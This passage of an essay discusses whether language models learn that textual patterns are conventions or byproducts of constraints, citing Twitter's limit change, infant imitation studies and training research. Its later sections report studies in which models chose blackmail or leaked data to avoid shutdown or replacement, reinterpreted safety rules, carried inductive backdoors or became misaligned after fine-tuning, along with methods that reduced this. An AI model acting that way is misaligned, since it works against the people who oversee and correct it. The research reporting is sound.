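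On new examples from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tried pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, while random guessing would give 50%. A model fails on these pairs if it has learned to assume that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. This shortcut can work well on ordinary examples.

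According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies divide into a group that used grammar with some success and a group that mostly ignored word order. Later researchers found that the two groups sit in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Training had led to two different solutions that the ordinary test could not distinguish.

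McCoy and colleagues suggest that when a learner's biases are weak, they favor many solutions equally, so the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one it reaches. This qualifies the view that biases decide, since both of those factors are matters of chance. In earlier work that they describe, McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. Copies of some types consistently learned the same rule, while copies of other types split between the two.

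Larger models can also rely on something that only accompanied the right answer in training. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, training them further on a smaller data set of facts from Wikipedia. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, so facts about countries always used one sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and facts about artistic genres used another.

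The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern for their area, but only 40% in a pattern from a different area. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. Larger models relied on the pattern about as much as smaller ones, and models post-trained to follow instructions relied on it about as much as models without that training.

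Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in models they had not trained. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell from 69% to 36% on a sentiment-judging task. This evidence is weaker, and the researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm the model's training data. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so a model with merely uneven accuracy would also show some drop. They did not test reasoning models. Nobody wrote the sentences in these experiments under a production constraint, so the study bears on conventions and byproducts only by analogy.

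*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, offers a closer analogy, because its models behaved as if they had inferred who was writing and when. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant replies with a name that was used in the 19th century but no longer is. The model then acted as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. It put the number of US states at 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, the examples used German names for cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, and the model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

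The training examples fit at least two explanations. The assistant might be a 19th-century speaker on every topic, or it might be a modern assistant that uses old names only for birds. Both make the training data equally likely, so in Bayesian terms the choice between them depends on the prior. Betley and colleagues suggest that the birds-only explanation is more complex for the model to represent. In pretraining, the model had read many 19th-century speakers, and presumably none who became old-fashioned only when asked about birds. They present this as speculation after the fact and say they have no general theory that predicts such results.

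The old names are conventions of their time, and the researchers did not vary any production constraint. Still, the model followed one of two explanations that fitted its fine-tuning data equally well, as the agent in the ticket example might. If Betley and colleagues are right about the reason, the bias that decided between them came largely from text outside the fine-tuning data. This makes it difficult to treat a model's biases and the evidence in its pretraining data as competing accounts of how it generalizes.

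Chance also affected how the models generalized. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to act like a particular US president when a prompt contained a code with that president's number, but left some presidents out of the training data. Some training runs reached perfect accuracy on the missing presidents, while others did no better than guessing, even though their performance on the training data looked similar.

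### Infants who can see the constraint

An observer can often see the constraints on a person's action as well as the action itself. Psychologists have tested whether infants take these constraints into account. In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff reported that 14-month-olds who had watched an adult switch on a lamp with the forehead often did the same a week later, although using a hand would have been easier.

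György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király changed the experiment in 2002. Some infants saw an adult whose hands were free, and others saw one who pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. Király, Csibra and Gergely report in *Beyond rational imitation* that 69% of the infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands had been free, compared with 21% when they had been occupied. The original interpretation was that infants thought the adult with the blanket had used her head because she had to, whereas the adult with free hands must have had some other reason.

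The experiment resembles a test of what infants attribute the head touch to, because the blanket constrained the adult but not the infant. Infants have a reason to copy the head touch if they treat it as the way to work the lamp, but not if they treat it as a result of the blanket. The percentages make the difference look slightly sharper than it is, since all the infants also touched the lamp with their hands.

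Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed a simpler explanation, that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may have distracted the infants from what she did with her head. They first repeated the original conditions and got a similar result, with 10 of 14 infants copying her when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. Then they let another group get used to the blanket during a five-minute warm-up. In that group, 11 of 15 infants copied her, even though her hands were just as occupied.

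They also tried the reverse, putting two red smileys on the table next to an adult with free hands. This time 8 of 15 infants copied, which did not differ significantly from either original condition. The result with the familiar blanket is therefore the better evidence for distraction. It is hard to explain if infants were reasoning about the constraint, because they had been able to see it for longer.

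Two of the three original authors have also revised their account. Király and colleagues write that the first version was close to unfalsifiable, because copying in one condition and not copying in the other both counted as rational. They now think that eye contact and speech lead infants to expect a lesson. If the adult's hands are free, nothing about the situation explains the head touch, so the infant learns that one ought to use the head, which is close to learning a convention. In their own experiments, infants copied the unusual action only after an adult had demonstrated it to them with eye contact and speech.

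The original difference does not always appear. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, ran two studies with 63 children in total and found no significant difference between visible and covered hands. But the adult in these studies did not pretend to be cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket less clear. One of the studies also had only 10 children in the group that saw the hands.

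So it is uncertain whether infants take a visible constraint into account. If Beisert and colleagues are right, infants mostly copy what they notice, and seeing the constraint helps only if the learner also tends to treat constraints as reasons for what people do. That tendency would be another inductive bias. A language model could likewise read about a character limit and still write as if the limit had not affected the style of the text.

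### Whether the bias could be a good one

The main objection to this view is that a bias can be systematic and can favour the right answer, so dependence on bias need not lead to bad or unpredictable results. McCoy and colleagues point out that people tend to arrive at similar generalizations about language despite hearing very different sentences as children. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. A model might acquire a similar bias in pretraining from text in which people explain and excuse what they and others do.

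Agreement between models is not enough to support the objection, because models can share a strong bias toward the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues also tested their 100 copies of BERT on pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", and no copy scored above 4%.

The bias would also have to match how often each cause occurs. A text-only learner with a fixed bias will treat identical archives the same way, whatever produced them, so it can't be right in every case. If 80% of omissions in workplace reports are conventions, a model that treats all of them as conventions will be right 80% of the time, as long as the proportion is the same wherever the model is used. To learn that proportion, somebody has to study cases in which the constraint changed and see what the writers did next.

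A bias that is usually right can still be worse than the opposite bias if its errors are more serious. With the penalties from the ticket example, listing side effects is the better policy unless an omission is more than about 91% likely to be a convention. If 80% of the omissions are conventions, a model that always treats them as byproducts is wrong four times as often as one that always treats them as conventions, but its average penalty is 0.8 instead of 2.

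None of these experiments tested whether models have a favourable bias about conventions and byproducts. A direct test would need a range of patterns with known causes, and text from before and after each constraint was lifted. Researchers could train many copies of a model on the earlier text, prompt them to write without the constraint, and compare the results with the later human text. If the copies' outputs agreed with each other and matched the human text more often than chance, that would be evidence of a favourable bias. If they also reliably did better than any rule that gave the same answer for every pattern, the earlier text must have contained some information about the causes.

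## The view that the text already contains the evidence

The archive in the ticket example came from one company with one character limit, but a pretraining collection holds telegrams, letters, text messages, emails and books by people who used pens, typewriters, keypads and keyboards. People also explain their own writing when they apologise for a short reply because they are on their phone, complain about word limits, or publish booklets like Ross's on how to save money on telegrams. On this view, the best way to predict such varied text is to learn how it depends on the conditions people wrote under, so a model does not need a lucky bias to learn this.

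Write *k* for the limit a writer faced. Leaving aside everything else the context reveals, a model's prediction for a text *T* is an average over the limits that might have applied:

p(*T* | context) = Σₖ p(*k* | context) p(*T* | *k*).

If the context makes the limit obvious, only one term of the sum matters, and the model can learn which patterns change with the limit.

### Twitter before and after 280 characters

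On 7 November 2017, Twitter raised the maximum length of a tweet from 140 characters to 280. Most users did not expect this, so they had no reason to change how they wrote beforehand. *How Constraints Affect Content* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2018) compared tweets of 136 to 140 characters from just before the change with tweets of the same length from just after it. Tweets of that length barely fit under the old limit, often because their writers had cut them down, but had about 140 characters to spare under the new one.

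The researchers took the same number of tweets from each user before and after the limit changed, so that a change in who was tweeting could not explain the results. This gave them about 12,000 pairs. They also compared tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which were short enough that the old limit had probably not affected them. If everyone on Twitter had started writing more formally that winter, these shorter tweets would have changed too.

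| Average number per tweet | 136–140 characters, before | 136–140 characters, after | 91–100 characters, before | 91–100 characters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "&" | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| "and" | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Definite articles | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Missing spaces after punctuation | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

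In the longer tweets, abbreviations and ampersands became rarer after the change, while "and" and "the" became more common. None of these changed in the shorter tweets, so the old limit was probably the cause. Gligorić and colleagues also count contractions among the limit's effects, but contractions fell by 0.10 per tweet in the shorter tweets, which were the control group, and by 0.09 in the longer ones. This suggests that something other than the limit was responsible. People do not seem to have left out the space after a comma to save characters, since they left it out slightly more often after the limit was raised.

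The effects were modest. About three quarters of the abbreviations remained after the change, and definite articles increased by only about 4%. Some of the remaining abbreviations may have been habit, since the data end in January 2018, soon after the change. Ampersands were still more than twice as common per character in the longer tweets as in the shorter ones, though neither group was short of space any more.

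In *How character limit affects language usage in tweets*, Boot, Tjong Kim Sang and colleagues (2019) found similar changes in Dutch. They analysed about 1.5 million tweets from the two weeks on either side of the change in limit. Abbreviations and other space-savers became rarer. As a share of all words, articles rose by about 6%, conjunctions by 5% and prepositions by 4%. These changes were larger than the ordinary drift between the first week and the second.

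But Boot and colleagues compared tweets of all lengths, and in their data the Dutch word for "I" became less common when the limit rose. Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change*, compared English tweets of equal length and found that "I" and "you" were the pronouns people had been most likely to drop to save space. The languages differ, but both results could hold even in one language. If people use the extra room for long tweets about public affairs, "I" can become a smaller share of all words even as people stop leaving it out. In that case, a model that learned only the overall frequencies in each period would wrongly predict that people leave out "I" more often when the limit is higher.

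### What disappeared and what persisted

The clearest byproduct of Twitter's 140-character limit was the number of tweets that ended exactly at it. *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2020) reports that 9% of English tweets were exactly 140 characters long before the change. Across the 20 languages where Twitter raised the limit, the share of tweets with 136 to 140 characters fell from 7.0% to 1.2% over the next two years. A smaller cluster formed just below the new limit of 280 characters and reached 1.5%.

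The most common tweet length barely moved, staying between 25 and 30 characters across those languages. For English, Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal reported 33 characters, one fewer than before. So the brevity of a typical tweet was not a byproduct of the 140-character limit. It may be a convention of the medium, or people may just not have much to say in most tweets, in which case it is neither a convention nor a byproduct.

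Automated accounts and third-party apps adapted more slowly than people. In English, Arabic and Indonesian, their tweet lengths still had a peak at 140 characters after the change. The ticket agent would do something similar if it kept to 300 characters in a system with no limit, although the peak in tweet lengths probably remained because nobody had updated the code.

A year after the change, Twitter reported that the use of "gr8" had fallen by 36%, "b4" by 13% and "sry" by 5%, according to Engadget's *Twitter explains why the switch to 280 characters was a good idea* (2018). The figures Engadget reports include no control group, so other changes in how people write could account for part of the decline. If the figures are roughly right, "gr8" depended on the limit more than "sry" did. But "sry" isn't necessarily a convention, because it also saves typing, and typing on a phone was no easier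 in 2018 than in 2017. Lifting one limit shows which patterns depended on it, but not whether the others depend on a different limit.

Byproducts can also be good for readers. Tweets that people had squeezed into 140 characters were 6% more likely to get at least one retweet than later tweets of the same length by the same users, though the difference reversed when the researchers matched tweets by hashtag instead of by user. *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media* (2019) describes an experiment in which crowd workers shortened posts to set lengths and other workers rated the results. On average, cutting posts by 10% to 20% worked best. An agent with no length limit might therefore do well to keep some of the brevity that a limit once forced on people.

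### What Twitter could tell before the change

Before 2017, Twitter's engineers tried to estimate from existing tweets how many people wanted more room, although no tweet in their database was longer than 140 characters. Tweet lengths well below the limit followed a log-normal curve, which is bell-shaped when length is on a logarithmic scale. There were more tweets near 140 characters than the curve predicted. The engineers interpreted the excess as tweets that people had cut to fit.

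The 2022 study by Gligorić and colleagues repeated the calculation. For tweets from the website, the excess was 18.35%, and after the change 24.81% of website tweets were longer than 140 characters. For tweets from phones, the figures were 9.06% and 10.88%. The website estimate was close in the first weeks, but over about six months people used the extra room more. The engineers had chosen 280 characters because they expected almost nobody to need more, but by the same method, 6.88% of website tweets were soon being squeezed to fit the new limit.

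So a constant limit can leave evidence of its effect if it constrains some texts and not others. The table also has an example in wording. Before the change, "&" was about five times as common in tweets of 136 to 140 characters as in tweets of 91 to 100 characters, though the longer tweets were less than one and a half times as long. Someone who had read only tweets from before the change could reasonably have guessed that people used "&" to save space. The same comparison would have missed the limit's effect on abbreviations, which were no more common per character near the limit than below it, but still declined when the limit rose. The ticket archive allows hardly any comparison of this kind, because most of its reports ran close to 300 characters.

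### Whether the text shows which limit applied

To learn from Twitter's change, a model needs a way to distinguish tweets written before it from those written after. A 200-character tweet is clearly from after the change, but the wording of a shorter one is usually weak evidence of its date. If a 138-character tweet never had more than one "&", the averages in the table would make an ampersand 0.16/0.11 ≈ 1.45 times as likely before the change as after. A reader who started out 50% confident that a tweet was old would be only 59% confident after seeing an ampersand in it. If the training data lacks dates and the tweets mention nothing datable, the model will mostly learn a mixture of the two periods. With equal numbers of tweets from each, it would predict 0.15 abbreviations per tweet, which is wrong for both.

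However, models can recover a good deal about a text's origins from its wording. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to identify which of 13 Guardian writers had written an article, using only a language model's internal activity after about the first hundred tokens. With activity from the model's later layers, the classifiers were right every time on articles they had not seen. The researchers say this was an easy test, and the writers may have covered different subjects. Still, the result shows that a model can represent something about a text's circumstances that the text does not state.

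Developers can also supply the information directly by putting a label in front of each document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Fan and colleagues found that detailed labels sped up training, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference.

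Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source of unlabeled text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings from 32 related artificial grammars and trained models with or without labels that identified the grammar. They then gave the models the start of an unlabeled string to complete. Given five symbols, the model trained without labels completed the string grammatically 81% of the time, and the model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, both succeeded a little over 80% of the time. A model trained with labels may therefore do badly on short requests that don't say where they come from, as is the case for many chatbot requests.

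Labelling has since moved from experiments into released models. The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, describes labels for content type, language, domain and source. Labels can also identify individual documents. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives each document its own identifier so that the model can cite the document behind an answer.

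Labels like these fall short of the evidence a model would need to separate byproducts from conventions. Gao and colleagues conclude from tests with scrambled web addresses that their labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A label for Twitter would put tweets from before and after the change in the same group. It would separate tweets from letters, but those differ in their readers and subjects as well as their length limits, so the comparison has the same flaw as comparing senior engineers with junior ones. Twitter's change is informative because so little else changed in those few weeks, but a model can use it only if it can date the tweets to within a few months.

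### Learning from other people's experiments

Bareinboim and colleagues showed that observations alone cannot determine the effects of some interventions. But people also write about interventions, in scientific papers, repair logs and accounts of what happened when somebody changed a rule. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. If a model's training data include the Twitter studies, they include the finding that the character limit made people abbreviate.

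Lampinen and colleagues tested how much an agent could learn by imitation alone. Each episode had five variables, A to E, and the links between them changed from one episode to the next. An expert first set each variable in turn and watched the others, then used what it had found to make one chosen variable as large as possible. In training, the agent learned to copy the expert's actions without acting itself, and D never affected E. The researchers then let the agent act in systems where E depended mainly on D. It carried out the experiments, used the new link, and got close to the best possible reward. An agent that had learned a similar strategy from text might ask an engineer why the old reports left out side effects.

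Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of convention and byproduct. Agents had to pick one object out of several, and in training the right object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so three rules fitted the data perfectly. The researchers also trained agents to predict a sentence explaining each success, such as one saying that the object was uniquely square. When these agents later had to choose between an object of unique shape and one of unique texture, they picked the one whose unique feature their explanations had mentioned.

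Explanations in a text collection could work the same way. If people write that they left out details because the box was full, a model could use that as evidence that the omission is a byproduct. But the agents followed the explanations they were given, and the set-up had no safeguard against false ones. An engineer may say "that's how we do it here" when the real reason was the 300-character box. The agents also received the explanations alongside the examples they explained, whereas in a pretraining collection a paper about abbreviations in tweets may be nowhere near the tweets. A model could learn to repeat the paper's findings without writing any differently.

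Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. After four worked examples, it could apply a strategy of experimenting to a feature that had not mattered in any of them, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers selected examples that worked well, and all of their test environments were small. They expected better results from models that also learned by acting. Current agents also learn this way, so when one experiments well, it is hard to know how much of the skill came from reading.

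### Limits that nobody wrote without

All of this evidence depends on some authors having written without the limit in question. But every human author needed sleep, worked at human speed, and had one life. If a pattern results from one of these limits, the archive has no authors without that limit for comparison.

Some of these limits did vary within a range. People write both rested and exhausted, and some have a day for a job that others must finish in an hour. That variation helps show which patterns the limits caused, but an AI agent may be far outside the range. Suppose that people looking for the cause of a computer fault try six things if they have an hour, 24 if they have four hours and 48 if they have eight. They may carry on until they run out of time, or they may share an understanding that about 50 attempts is thorough enough, which hardly anyone has had the time to reach. Both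 explanations fit everything people have written about such searches. But an agent that can make 100,000 attempts in a day would make all of them under the first explanation and stop at about 50 under the second. People's estimates of how long a task will take raise a similar difficulty.

Having only one life also matters more to some people than to others. An 80-year-old has more reason than a 20-year-old to leave out the long version. But they differ in many other ways, and both expect to die eventually.

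People write about having no such limits in stories about immortals, ghosts and robots. But these stories show what a mortal author imagines, and the author may be following the conventions of the genre. People's explanations of how these limits affect their writing have the same weakness. A Twitter user who blames the character limit for her abbreviations can compare her tweets with her emails, but if she says that life is too short for long emails, she has no emails written without that limit to compare. AI systems now produce a great deal of text without human bodies or human speed, but like the ticket agent's own reports, this text cannot show what people would have done without those limits.

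Other evidence exists in the world but is scarce in the training data. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website Schneier on Security, argues that models learn from written language and scripted speech, and have very little access to the unscripted conversation that makes up most of human speech. For example, online arguments leave a permanent record, but the conversations in which people later make up usually do not. The essay illustrates the problem with Cicero, who wrote 10% of all surviving Latin and whose work contains 70% of the surviving uses of the word "republic". This has made Romans in general seem more devoted to their republic than the evidence supports.

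Ordinary speech matters here because people write under particular conditions: they can revise, and their readers cannot interrupt. A full paragraph with no pauses may be a byproduct of those conditions or a convention for presenting a thought, and unscripted conversation would help to tell which. The essay criticizes ChatGPT for answering "I hate Beth!" with a speech far longer than anyone would make face to face, and attributes this to training on written language, though post-training could also be the reason. Recordings could supply the missing speech. The essay mentions a startup that offers to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, but predicts that privacy concerns will prevent collection on a large scale.

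### Which constraints text can identify

Text is most useful as evidence of limits that came from a medium or a device. Character limits, telegraph tariffs and awkward keypads came and went while people kept writing about much the same things. The evidence is best when a limit changed suddenly, as Twitter's did, and the dates have survived. When the only comparison is between two media, such as telegrams and letters, a difference can suggest that a pattern is a byproduct, but it might also come from who was writing to whom.

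Text can be enough to identify the effects of fatigue, speed and time within the range that people have experienced. If rested people write more complete reports than tired people, it's reasonable to guess that someone who never tired would write reports at least as complete as those by rested people. But the text doesn't show how much more complete they would be, and the guess gets worse the more an agent differs from any human writer.

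The effects of having a human body at all, or only one life, cannot be identified from human text alone. What a model does without these limits will therefore depend on its inductive bias and later training.

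## The view that later training decides

The ticket company can tell its agent why the engineers left out side effects, or what a report should contain now that there is no limit. AI developers can do the same on a larger scale, because they control every stage of training after pretraining. On this view, it does little harm if human text doesn't make the cause of a pattern clear, since later training can supply the explanation.

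Bayes' rule gives the view some support. The old reports do not change the odds between the convention and byproduct explanations. If the company first trains the agent on something that moves the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of the byproduct explanation, they will stay there after the agent trains on the reports. A small amount of well-chosen text could therefore settle the question, however large the archive is.

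The developer doesn't need to know the true cause. Perhaps the engineers did have a convention of putting side effects in the team's chat, but the company has since closed the chat. The developer could still train the agent on the byproduct explanation, so that the agent lists side effects now that the limit is gone.

### Reasons first, examples second

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested a way to teach a model the reasons for its intended behavior before training it on examples of that behavior. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. After pretraining, the researchers trained a model on varied AI-written documents that discussed a spec and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tuned the model on example conversations that followed the spec, and tested it in situations unlike the examples.

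In their simplest experiment, the example conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a general liking for affordable things or for American things, or from no wider value at all. The researchers started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations.

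The first copy preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, which the cheese conversations had not covered. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. To test whether the documents alone could explain these results, the researchers also trained copies on the documents but not on the cheese conversations. Those copies showed the values less strongly in the new areas. The cheese conversations therefore strengthened the values, and the documents determined which value was strengthened.

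This experiment is close to what the ticket company needs, since the examples were the same and only the stated reason differed. But both reasons were values rather than production constraints, so it applies to conventions and byproducts only by analogy.

Li and colleagues also tested the method in an agentic setting, where a model acts through tools over many steps instead of only answering. The model handled a company's email, discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The fine-tuning examples were all single chat exchanges. With documents and fine-tuning together, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

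That comparison depends on how many examples the developer uses. When the researchers increased the number of conversations towards 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, with rates near zero in both cases. The documents may therefore supply an explanation that the model would otherwise need many more examples with reasoning to learn.

To compare the effects of reasons and rules, they also wrote three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and a third, about as long as the second, split each rule into many detailed rules. Both kinds of addition reduced harmful behaviour. The explanations did more to prevent one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules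 and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

The ticket company could likewise explain to the agent that reports used to be short because the box was small, or list everything a report should now include. This evidence suggests that either would help, although the explanation might also lead the agent to include details the company forgot to list.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

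Anthropic has used related methods on its own products. Its Claude 4 models, from 2025, sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered two explanations. Post-training might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour, or it might have failed to cover such situations. The researchers think the second explanation is largely right. At the time, the great majority of the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. They suggest that when a model with tools faced a dilemma, it fell back on its "pretraining prior", continuing the scene as a dramatic story and acting as an AI would be likely to act, based on the pretraining text.

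Several results fit this account. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 did more harm when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced harmful behaviour, though the stories were not about blackmail. Harmful behaviour also became less common during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if that stage had caused it. But the stories could have reduced the behaviour whatever its original cause, and the researchers call the fallback to pretraining a hypothesis.

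If they are right, the view that later training decides needs a qualification. Anthropic's training decided how the model behaved in chat but left its behaviour with tools as pretraining had shaped it. A developer could likewise train a model to attribute a pattern to one cause in conversation and find that it acts on a different attribution when it does the work itself.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of closing the gap. They measured the average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and did not give in. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Next they produced transcripts using extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established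 rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant behaved just as well in these transcripts as in the first set, but was more likely to discuss the ethics of what it was doing. The best set of this kind reduced the rate to about 3%.

The difference between 15% and 3% is the best evidence here that reasons matter as well as actions, though the extra instructions may also have improved the responses in other ways. Response quality clearly mattered in another of their data sets, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice brought the rate to about 1%, as good as the result from about 85 million tokens of the transcripts about temptation. The rate was 19% when they left out the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it.

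OpenAI has also reported broad effects from later training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour in areas the training had not covered. A developer may therefore not have to anticipate every situation if the training is varied enough.

### Explaining a behaviour away

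Sometimes the examples that a developer needs also contain a pattern it doesn't want. The ticket company wants its agent to learn how to repair mail servers from the old reports without learning to leave things out. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose adding an instruction to produce the unwanted pattern to the training examples, then removing the instruction when the model is in use.

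In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to other questions. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

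Statisticians call the reasoning behind this "explaining away." A reader who learns that the report box was full has less reason to think a convention explains why a side effect is missing. Similarly, if the prompt asks for Spanish, that request explains the Spanish, so training is less likely to make the model use Spanish regardless of the prompt.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put this into a formula. Let π₀(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x* before reinforcement learning, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for that answer. A number β sets how strongly the procedure penalises the model for moving away from where it started. The best the model can do under these terms is

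π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

Suppose that the reward adds up contributions from separate properties of the answer, such as accuracy and brevity, and that *c*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) scores how clearly the answer has property *i*. Then, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt,

log π\*(*y* | *x*) = log π₀(*y* | *x*) + (1/β) Σᵢ log *c*ᵢ(*x*, *y*).

Now let *u* be the unwanted property and *P*ᵤ a prompt that asks for it. The prompt makes answers with this property more likely even before training:

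log π₀(*y* | *x*, *P*ᵤ) − log π₀(*y* | *x*) ≈ λ log *c*ᵤ(*x*, *y*).

If the target answers stay the same, training now has to add only (1/β − λ) log *c*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) of the unwanted property, which is zero when λ equals 1/β.

In the ticket example, suppose the agent omits side effects in 20% of its reports before training, while the old reports omit them 95% of the time. Training then has to raise the odds of an omission from 1:4 to 19:1, a factor of 76. Now suppose the company writes a note above every old report that the box holds 300 characters, and with this note the untrained agent already omits side effects 90% of the time. The note has raised the odds to 9:1, a factor of 36, so training only has to raise them by a further factor of about 2.

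The formula applies to training by reward and treats the properties as independent, whereas Tan and colleagues fine-tuned on fixed examples. Their results still agree with its main implication, that a prompt works only if it makes the unwanted behaviour more likely to begin with. A prompt with similar wording that did not describe the behaviour had no such effect. In another experiment, after they taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The equivalent prompt for capitals, "You are Alice", worked less well.

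An earlier experiment comes even closer to giving a model the circumstances behind a text. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant gave users insecure code they had not asked for. The models then behaved badly on topics unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. As a control, the team kept the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

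The assistant's responses were the same in both versions of the data. A teacher's request explains the insecure code much as a full box explains a short report, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the educational setting works as a kind of inoculation.

### Where the old behaviour comes back

Later work found misalignment in the educational models too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, as before, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were part of a message about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%.

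Inoculation prompts can leave similar traces. In one test, the training data gave the assistant details from Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without that prompt but nearly always did with it. Many also did so when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If the ticket agent learned in this way, a note saying that reports have no character limit might have the same effect as the old notes about the limit and lead the agent to write a short report.

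The formula for explaining away could not have ruled this out. It gives the amount that training has to add while the prompt is present, but the model's behavior without the prompt depends on how it generalizes from prompted examples to unprompted ones. If every example has the prompt, the data contain no unprompted cases, and the developer faces the original problem again, with the prompt in place of the character limit.

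Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this by leaving the inoculation prompt off clean examples, which have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. They show these examples under many different prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and use the inoculation prompt for the rest. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training. Across six pairs of traits, models trained this way showed the unwanted trait much less often under unrelated prompts than models trained with ordinary inoculation, and they kept more of the wanted trait.

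For the ticket company, a clean example would be a good report that lists side effects. The old archive has few of these, so the company may have to write them itself. That is feasible for one omission, but the company would then be showing the agent what to do rather than relying on the explanation alone.

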